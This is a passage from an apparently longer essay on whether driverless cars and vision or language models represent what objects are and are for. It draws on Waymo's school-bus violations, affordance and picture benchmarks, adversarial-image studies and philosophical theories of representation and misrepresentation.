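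NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. The car drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. That could explain why the car set off, but probably not why it kept going once it had rounded the bus and the stop arm was ahead of it.

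Waymo gave a fuller explanation of such incidents in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault developed in four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was giving way, the software calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
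4. The software put this aim ahead of staying still, so the car drove on.

The cars already had a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The immediate error was therefore in prediction, and the driving rules turned it into a traffic violation. Recognition seems to have worked, since the cars first gave way to the bus. As a remedy, Waymo changed the rules so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. This is the company's own account, and the form's field for the cause of the defect is blank.

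If the account is accurate, the software did represent something about what the bus was doing. It had an internal state representing that the car might be in the bus's way, and this affected how the car drove. That state was wrong, much as Cruise's software was wrong about the hidden front of a bus. The software evidently took too little account of why the bus had stopped. A bus that is letting children on or off isn't trying to move, so a stationary car can't be holding it up. The corrected car doesn't need to represent that reason either, because a rule to stay still while the lights flash is enough to produce the right behaviour.

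A later incident, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, went wrong in a different way. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Its system then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop.

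The question was about both the kind of vehicle and its current role, and it is unclear from the report which of these the system was unsure about. The person who answered wrongly presumably knew what school buses are for. Someone can have the concept of a school bus and still be mistaken about what a particular bus is doing, so a similar mistake by a car doesn't show that its software lacks any such concept.

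Investigators have not ruled out problems with recognition in other incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how its system detects and classifies stopped school buses, and what part remote workers play. Waymo also met the Austin school district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This suggests the cars may have had trouble recognising some signals.

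The recall did not end the incidents. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, the Austin district had counted 23 by late January, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four of Austin's came after the November update. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), so it must be counting many that the January figures did not include. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.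 NHTSA is still trying to find out what caused the later incidents, so the explanation in the recall report may apply only to the earlier ones.

### Tests with hidden names

Crashes and traffic violations are poor tests of what a system represents, because many different software failures can cause them. Researchers can test this more directly by giving a model an object and having it work out what the object can do. But the model may recall the answer from the object's name. The sentence "a knife is for cutting" appears in many texts, and a model can repeat it without using any information about blades.

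Jiang and colleagues hid the object's name by turning the test into a text-only game of Twenty Questions for language models. The model receives eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through", and has to find the one that belongs to a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. A second model answers these questions and blocks any about other topics. The test has 1,009 games, covering 454 objects and 59 affordances.

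The best of 15 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 45.9 per cent of the games, while people solved 64.2 per cent of a sample. Random guessing would solve 12.5 per cent. The models did best when the answer depended on a single property. They solved about 55 per cent of the games about conducting heat, where it is enough to know that the object is metal. They solved only 3.8 per cent of those about sinking in water, which also depends on whether the object is hollow and whether it absorbs water.

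When Jiang and colleagues gave the models the object's name and asked them to choose from the eight affordances, the scores on a sample of 295 games rose to between 54.6 and 75.6 per cent. This shows how much a name can help, but the tasks also differ because the game requires a model to think of useful questions as well as draw conclusions from the answers. A model that reasons well from properties may still lose because it asks about the wrong ones. The researchers found that the models' questions revealed very little after the fifth turn.

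They also altered the objects in 30 games. For example, they made a bladed tool out of a soft, flexible material, so that a different affordance became the right answer. The original answer stayed on the list as a decoy.

| Model | Original games solved, out of 30 | Altered games solved, out of 30 | Altered games in which it chose the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | None |
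| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | None |

GPT-5 solved only four fewer games after the changes, which could be due to chance. The models rarely chose the old answer, which is some evidence that they were using the properties. But nobody had told them that the object was a bladed tool, so they had little reason to think of cutting. A harder test would be to tell a model that an object is a knife with a soft rubber blade, and then ask what it can do.

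### Tests with pictures

Vision-language models have a further step to manage, since they must find the relevant properties in a picture. Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, tested three OpenAI models on pictures of 19 objects with moving parts, such as doors, drawers and buttons. The models had to choose the right action for one part of each object, for example pushing or pulling. Sattigeri varied what the models received along with the picture:

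| Information given | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and object's name | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| Picture, object's name and part's location | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| Picture, object's name and part's name | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Object's name and part's name, no picture | 58% | 63% | 89% |

A program that always gave the most common action would score 53 per cent. No model beat that score when shown where the part was, although the models reproduced the location almost perfectly. Models did beat it when given the part's name, but the names were terms like "hinge door" and "slider button", from which a model can work out the action without a picture. GPT-5 did better when it received no picture.

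These results suggest that GPT-5 could connect words such as "button" with pushing but was much worse at connecting a picture of a button with pushing. Pictures did help GPT-4o mini. Given both the name and the location, it scored 16 out of 19 with the picture and nine without it. With so few objects and one attempt at each question, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Sattigeri also asked 74 questions about a different part of the same object, where the change of part changed the right answer. GPT-5 gave the new action 86 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply giving the usual action for that kind of object. But the question named the new part, and Sattigeri did not repeat this test without pictures, so GPT-5 may have answered from the words alone. GPT-5 also failed all nine questions in which the action changed from pushing to lifting, perhaps because it almost never answered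 "lift" to any question.

Networks trained specifically on affordances, or what objects enable, do better with unfamiliar things. In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026), CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, scored 48 and 45 per cent at inferring affordances, which is close to chance. A model trained for the task scored 86.3 per cent on kinds of object not in its training data. It had already learned the affordances in that test, so the result shows that it could recognise familiar functions in new objects.

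None of these tests involved vehicles, and the OpenAI models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do considerably better, as GPT-6.1 did on the shell game.

### Two readings of a correct answer

Many vision-language models can say what a bus is for, and people disagree about what this shows. On one view, a model that uses the idea correctly in enough new situations has grasped it. Suppose a model can explain why a bus without seats might still get a crowd home from a football match, and why a truck would be better for moving 40 mattresses. A teacher would accept such answers as evidence that a child understood what buses are for, so it is fair to ask why a model should have to do more.

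Others object that the model's words are not tied to perception or action. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. The model may produce the sentence "buses carry passengers" without connecting it to the yellow shape in a picture or to the need to slow down beside an open door. Smith made a similar complaint about the programs that mislabelled a child's wagon.

Someone who has only read about submarines can know what they are for, so understanding a thing's purpose can't require having seen or used one. A critic can reply that the reader has seen water and boats, and connects the new word to those. The disagreement is then about whether a model has enough such connections.

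The evidence so far is mixed. Jiang and colleagues' altered games count slightly against the idea that models only repeat the usual facts about familiar objects. Sattigeri's results support the critics, because the models did much better with a part's name than with its location. But Sattigeri also describes a model that is connected to action, RT-2, which turns pictures and instructions directly into a robot's movements. He also cites ManipBench, which tests reasoning about how a robot should handle objects. In its hardest category, objects with moving parts, 33 versions of various models averaged about 40 per cent, while people scored about 99 per cent.

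### A test that could separate them

A test that separates these readings would need to use an unfamiliar, unnamed vehicle and measure what the system does as well as what it says. Researchers could let a vision-language model drive a simulated car behind a vehicle of a new design, neither clearly a bus nor clearly a truck. In one version of the video, ten people climb into the vehicle through a side door. In the other, workers load ten crates through the same door. After the door closes, the two versions are identical, and a minute later the vehicle stops at the kerb.

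The researchers would then record whether the car slows down as it approaches the door, and separately ask the model what might come out. For the driving, they could calculate

$$E = P(\text{slows} \mid \text{people}) - P(\text{slows} \mid \text{crates})$$

If the car slows in 80 of 100 runs after people get in and in 30 of 100 after workers load crates, $E$ is 0.5. A car that always slows near an unfamiliar vehicle has an $E$ of zero, even if it drives safely. The researchers could calculate a similar figure for the answers.

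| Do the answers depend on the load? | Does the driving depend on the load? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information in both speech and action |
| Yes | No | Its words are not connected to its driving |
| No | Yes | It can act on information that it cannot put into words |
| No | No | It did not keep or use the information |

The critics would predict the second row. They would find the first hard to explain unless the model had trained on similar scenes. A car might also fail to slow because the model drives badly, so the researchers should first check that it slows for people in plain view.

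This version tests whether the model represents the vehicle's current role. To test separately whether it represents the vehicle's purpose, the researchers could load crates into a vehicle with rows of seats visible through the open door. A model that represents both should identify the vehicle as built for people but now carrying goods, and should drive accordingly.

The same method would work for towing. Two videos could show a pickup close behind a truck, with a tow bar connecting them in only one video. In both, another car then hides the gap and the truck starts to turn. A model that represents the pickup's role should predict that the pickup will follow the truck if there was a tow bar, and should predict this less confidently if there wasn't.

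## Do changing labels show that a system has no concept of what it names?

The argument from changing labels needs no experiment with an unfamiliar vehicle, only a video in which the word on the screen changes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system labelled one vehicle "truck" in one frame and "bus" in another that looked almost the same.
2. The label shows what the system takes the vehicle to be.
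3. Anything with the concept of a bus would take the vehicle for the same kind of thing both times.
4. So the system has no concept of a bus.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The first premise is usually true. A classifier labels whole pictures, but detectors label individual objects, and those labels also change from frame to frame.

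It is more doubtful that the label shows what the system takes the vehicle to be. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier can't report this difference, because it has to pick whichever label on its list matches best. Its "bus" label may mean only that the image looks more like a bus than like anything else on the list. Even a probability close to 1 doesn't establish that the system takes the vehicle to be a bus, since softmax only compares each score with the others.

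The third premise confuses having a concept with applying it well. A person who has lost their glasses may call a distant vehicle a truck and then a bus, but still know what a bus is. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone makes the same distinction for machines, between performance, which is what a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying ability that test conditions can hide. One remedy he proposes is to give the machine some human limitations, or to give people some of the machine's.

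### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a network give the wrong label. For example, they changed photographs of cats until ten networks labelled them as dogs. The changes were visible but small, at most 32 brightness levels out of 255, and the animal remained easy to recognise. Each network had an extra layer in front that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the human eye does.

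Thirty-eight people then saw such pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of two labels. The pairs were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage.

Any damage to a picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested photographs with the pattern of changes added upside down. The upside-down pattern hardly affected two networks that hadn't been used to make the pictures, and it affected people less than the original pattern did. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original pattern than with the upside-down one, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables but only borderline for spiders and snakes.

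In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane, altered to make networks label it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people more often chose the one the alteration favoured, so the changes had pushed them towards a particular wrong answer.

The effect is small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) note in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent, whereas networks mislabel such pictures with high confidence. But a person who briefly mistakes a cat for a dog still has both concepts, so the third premise is false as it stands. Several of the same researchers later tested subtler changes, and *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that these affect people too.

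A sceptic can repair the premise by adding "given enough time to look". With no time limit, people generally labelled the altered photographs correctly. The networks in this study can't benefit from more time, because they perform the same calculation however long the picture stays on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that extra time helps people because it lets them use the brain's feedback connections, which these networks lack. Such explanations call for caution, because a case study in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) suggests that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that other researchers had thought required it.

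### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can work out why a network gives a strange label. In their first experiment, people saw 48 patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". They chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. Seven further experiments changed the choice of labels, the question or the kind of picture.

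Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues went back to the data and calculated how often people agreed on average:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
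| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can differ so much because, with 48 labels and 48 pictures, chance produces one match on average. Anyone with two matches therefore counted as above chance, and so did half of the people with exactly one. If blindfolded people chose at random, the share counted would be

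$$P(\text{2 or more}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{exactly 1}) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

So 45 per cent of people guessing without seeing the pictures would seem to agree with the network. The real figures of 88 and 90 per cent are much higher, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the network on even half of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then showed 200 people ten of the patterns, with four labels each. The network had labelled a bright orange curve "volcano" with more than 99 per cent confidence. When the other three labels were also things with bright orange curves, such as a table lamp, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. When the other labels were random, people agreed 49.8 per cent of the time, apparently because they could use colour and rough shape to rule out bad answers.

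For a new set of static-like pictures, agreement was no better than chance. The last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10 per cent of the time when the alternative labels were plausible.

Dujmović and colleagues have the better case in arguing that these networks do not recognise things as people do. People and networks share some errors, mostly where a picture contains something like the named object. But a system can have a concept of buses and still make mistakes that no person would make. For example, a dog that knows its owner's car by the sound of the engine will confuse cars that sound alike, even if they look nothing alike.

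### Brittle recognition

A better sceptical argument than any single mistake is that a system can give correct labels without recognising what they name. In her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to separate photographs of animals from photographs without animals. The network relied on blurred backgrounds, which are common when a photographer focuses on an animal, so its correct answers didn't show that it could recognise animals.

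The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He points out that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, and argues that the patterns such networks extract are more superficial than they appear. His examples include programs that play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One program became famous for learning to tunnel through the wall. But a similar program failed when other researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height, which is hard to explain if it had any concept of walls and tunnels.

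The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested recognised most ordinary views of 3D models but very few random ones. Someone who understood what a bus is would recognise one lying on its roof. The likeliest explanation for these results is that the network had learned how buses usually look in photographs. A label that changes from frame to frame adds a little to this evidence, but a constant label would not have weakened it much.

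The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that learning how things look can go further than this suggests. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people form general ideas by abstracting from what they perceive, but couldn't explain how. A general idea of a triangle seems to require picturing a triangle with no particular shape, which is impossible. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that convolutional networks show how abstraction can work without such a picture. Each layer reduces the effect of differences that don't matter to the category, such as position and angle, so very different views of a triangle produce increasingly similar activity. Buckner thinks that what these views come to share is much like the general idea the empiricists wanted.

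Some of the evidence fits Buckner's account. InceptionV1, for example, has units that respond to dog heads facing either way, which is a small case of such abstraction. But Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts changed labels more often when they used deeper layers, the opposite of what the account would lead one to expect. The networks they tested abstracted well enough to recognise most ordinary photographs but were poor at ignoring differences as small as a one-pixel shift.

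Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study of networks trained only on adversarial images. These networks classified new, ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must contain patterns that correlate with the category, even though people don't notice them. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

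This weakens the claim that a bizarre error shows that the network lacks information, because the network may be using a real regularity that people can't see. A sceptic can fairly answer that a faint texture common in photographs of buses has nothing to do with what makes something a bus. But a row of windows is also only a sign of a bus, and people rely on it.

### Harnad on names

Other sceptics raise an objection that would apply even if the labels never changed. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone, where each definition leads only to more meaningless marks. He thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who use it.

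An image classifier is not quite in this position, because its label depends on light from the vehicle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, which is built from explicit symbols and rules. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution, because they could learn which features reliably separate horses from everything else and so connect the word "horse" to horses.

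But Harnad did not think this connection was enough for meaning. He called a set of names attached to the right things "just an inert taxonomy", because the system can't combine the names into statements. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. A classifier with "horse" and "stripes" on its list couldn't use that definition.

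Harnad's objection applies to the ordinary classifier whether or not its labels change. It applies less clearly to later systems that combine words with pictures. SAM 3 can find a school bus from the phrase "yellow school bus", and vision-language models can answer questions about combinations of things. Harnad now asks for more than words, and in *Language Writ Large* (2024) he distinguishes a machine that could pass as a person in written conversation from one that could also do what people do with their bodies and senses, with its words grounded in those abilities. A driverless car has some of these physical and sensory abilities, but only for driving.

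Harnad also distinguishes discrimination (judging whether two things are the same or different) from identification (naming a thing). He points out that one can tell things apart without knowing what they are. A tracker that follows a mislabelled bus does something similar.

### Cantwell Smith on getting it wrong

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith set a higher standard. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell quotes him on the question behind his work, what must be true of a system for it to "register an object as an object in the world". He answered that there must be a right and a wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". He also held that the system must take itself to be something that can know objects. He thought current machines represent the world in ways that matter to their users, but he said of the machines, "Nothing matters to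 them".

On this view, the change from "truck" to "bus" is less of a problem than the lack of any response to it. A person who had called one vehicle both things would realise that at least one label was wrong and look again to find out which. A single-image classifier has no mechanism for treating the two labels as a conflict.

Some systems do respond to conflicting labels. Roboflow's program counts votes, and SAM 3 keeps a running score. Cantwell Smith could reply that the programmers wanted the right label and the program only counts. He called this sort of processing reckoning, as opposed to judgment, which involves a commitment to the world and responsibility for getting it right. According to the summary of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, nothing in AI as then conceived came close to what judgment requires. Mitchell's own view is that this is still true and that chatbots have no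 self for which anything is at stake.

Cantwell Smith's account is attractive as a description of human understanding at its best, but it seems too strict as a condition for representing an object at all. Five-month-olds who expected a hidden box to block a screen probably did not take themselves to be knowers. Tyler Burge's complaint about Quine applies here too, because a creature can represent bodies before it can reflect on doing so. Cantwell Smith's argument gives a reason to deny that these systems have full human understanding, but it leaves open whether they have something simpler.

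### Why "bus" and not "bus or truck"?

The sceptical argument also assumes that one of the two labels was a mistake. Suppose a state inside a network becomes active for buses and for some trucks in bright glare. People say the state means "bus" and the trucks cause errors, but if a state means whatever activates it, this one means "bus or truck in glare" and makes no errors.

This is the disjunction problem, named after the "or". It arises because information can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as whatever can be learned from a thing's causes, and representation as what the thing is meant to represent. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke produced by something else isn't an error. A state can be wrong only if there is a standard it can fail to meet.

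In practice, researchers judge a system's labels against the ones people give. Elsayed and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it differed from the one people had given the original photograph. They admit that it is hard to say what an altered picture truly depicts, since it no longer shows a real scene.

The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested in 1981 that learning sets the standard for using a word correctly. While a child is learning "bus", someone corrects the child until only buses prompt the word. After that, the word means "bus", and a child who says it in response to a truck has made an error. This account suits classifiers unusually well, since their training has a definite end and engineers can check every picture used in it.

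The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the end of training does not change what would activate the state. If a truck in glare had appeared during training, it would have activated the state then too. So the state was already linked to "bus or truck in glare", even though the training pictures happened not to include such trucks.

Fodor's own answer, from the late 1980s, is that errors depend on correct responses, but not the reverse. Trucks in glare activate the state only because buses do, while buses would activate it even if trucks didn't. Researchers could test for something like this in a network. They could retrain it until a truck in glare no longer produces "bus", and check that it still recognises buses. Then they could retrain a second copy of the original network to stop responding to buses, and see whether trucks in glare stop producing "bus" as well.

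But the same comparison may show that the state means something other than "bus". If buses activate the state only because they have rows of windows, and a row of windows on a train would activate it even if buses didn't, then by Fodor's rule the state means "row of windows". Responding to the truck in glare would still be an error, as would responding to a painted row of windows, but failing to respond to a bus without windows would no longer be one.

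### Can human labels supply a function?

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead explain misrepresentation in terms of function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something, and it misrepresents when it is active but that thing is absent. Dretske later adopted a similar view, in which learning is one source of a state's function.

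Millikan and Neander disagree about how to work out what a signal's job is. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly flies. Millikan looks at what uses the signal. The frog's stomach benefits only if the thing is food, so she takes the signal to mean something like "food here". Neander takes it to mean that something small, dark and moving is present, because that is what the visual system producing the signal responds to. On her account, the frog makes no visual error when it snaps at a pellet thrown by an experimenter.

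A system might label a truck "bus" because it looks just like one in bad light. On Millikan's approach, the label is an error if the part of the system that uses it needed the object to be a bus. On Neander's approach, it may not be an error, since the network responded as it should to the features in front of it. A changing label could then be correct each time, because it reports one set of features and then another.

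Training on human labels looks like a good source of functions. The training procedure strengthened the state because it was active for pictures labelled "bus", so the state is there because of what it goes with. But it went with the label, with buses, and with things that look like buses, since nearly every training picture labelled "bus" both showed a bus and looked like one. These differ when labellers make mistakes. If they labelled some trucks "bus", the training procedure rewarded the network for doing the same, which suggests that its job was to repeat the labellers' answers.

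An engineer would reply that the wrong labels were errors in the data and that the system's job was always to recognise buses. On this view, "bus" keeps its ordinary meaning, but the standard for a correct label comes from what the engineer wanted, just as the standard for a correct thermometer reading comes from what its maker wanted. Millikan accepts that makers can give things functions in this way. Harnad would say that the meaning is then still in people's heads.

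A label has a stronger claim to its own standard of correctness when something in the world depends on it. In Uber's car, the label helped determine where the software expected an object to go, and the actual movement of the person on the road could show that prediction to be right or wrong. Video world models don't need human labels for training because later parts of the video show whether a prediction was wrong, although people chose prediction as the task.

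### Information, use and error

Harding (2023) turns these ideas into tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Drawing on earlier theories, including Nicholas Shea's, she proposes that an internal state represents a property if the state carries information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. She wrote the tests for language models, but they can be applied to vision.

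Researchers test for information with a probe. Let $Z$ be whether a vehicle is a bus or a truck, $h$ the activity in a layer, and $L$ the probe's average loss on new pictures, a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. With uncertainty $H$ measured in bits, the information that the layer carries is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

If half of the vehicles are buses, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns a 50% probability to "bus" has a loss of 1 bit and gives no evidence that the layer carries information about $Z$. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.7 bits of information about $Z$.

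To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers alter its internal activity so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay the same. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, if it gave "bus" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, both scores should move towards 0.5. If the label changes to "teapot", the researchers have probably damaged something else.

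To test for error, researchers take a case that the system gets wrong and change the activity so that probes give the true answer, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves as expected, the state had been misrepresenting the property. Harding stresses that this differs from not representing the property at all, in which case there is nothing to correct.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A car can represent a school bus correctly and still drive past it. But in the dispute about labels, no one could call "truck" a mistake unless error were possible. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that whether a state misrepresents depends on what we assume about the system's task, or about the form in which the rest of the system can use the information.

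A system can meet all three conditions without having a concept. A thermostat's sensor carries information about the temperature, the thermostat uses that information to switch on the heating, and the sensor gives a wrong reading if it is beside a lamp. Few people would say that a thermostat has a concept of temperature.

**A single-image classifier.** A good classifier passes the test easily for the kind of vehicle, perhaps too easily. Its last layer carries information about "bus", and the scores depend directly on that layer, so pushing its activity towards "bus" changes the label to "bus" by simple arithmetic. A more informative test would use a feature that isn't on the list of labels, such as windows. When the label for a bus changes to "truck", researchers could restore only the signal for windows to check whether the network's failure to detect them caused the change.

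The classifier has no concept of a lasting individual, because no part of it ever receives the activity from both of two frames. A researcher could compare that activity to see whether it matches, and a frame may contain a number plate that identifies the bus, but the classifier can't make the comparison itself. *Use and usability* makes the same point about brains, where a state that can't influence another area is not usable there. The classifier therefore has no representation of how many vehicles there have been, so it isn't misrepresenting one vehicle as two when the label changes.

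The tracker SORT gives the opposite result. Its record carries information about one particular vehicle's position and speed, which it uses to match the next box. If someone replaced a bus's stored position with that of a nearby car, the bus's number would probably move to the car. When SORT swaps two vehicles' numbers by itself, correcting the records would swap them back. So SORT can misrepresent which vehicle is which, but it has no information about what kind of thing it is following.

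A tracker that locks an object's label stores what kind of object it is, and can store the wrong kind, but a program that only prints the label barely uses it. Uber's software used the label to predict how the object would move. By Harding's test, the label in Uber's car, though it changed several times, was a better candidate for a representation of kind than a steady label that is only displayed on a screen.

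The video world model V-JEPA 2 shows why we need to test separately whether a system has information and whether it uses it. Its encoder contained information about a ball inside a box, but its predictor used little of that information. Whether the model represented the hidden ball therefore depends on which part of the model had to use the information.

After Xie and Alanwar's extra training, the predictor did use it and could also be wrong. It often kept predicting a ball when later frames showed that the ball had gone. The original predictor could seldom make that mistake, because it seldom predicted a hidden ball for long.

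These tests used a ball, so they don't show whether such a model represents buses as a kind. Its training favours distinguishing buses from trucks only where doing so helps predict the video. For instance, people are more likely to step out of a bus than a truck when it stops at the kerb.
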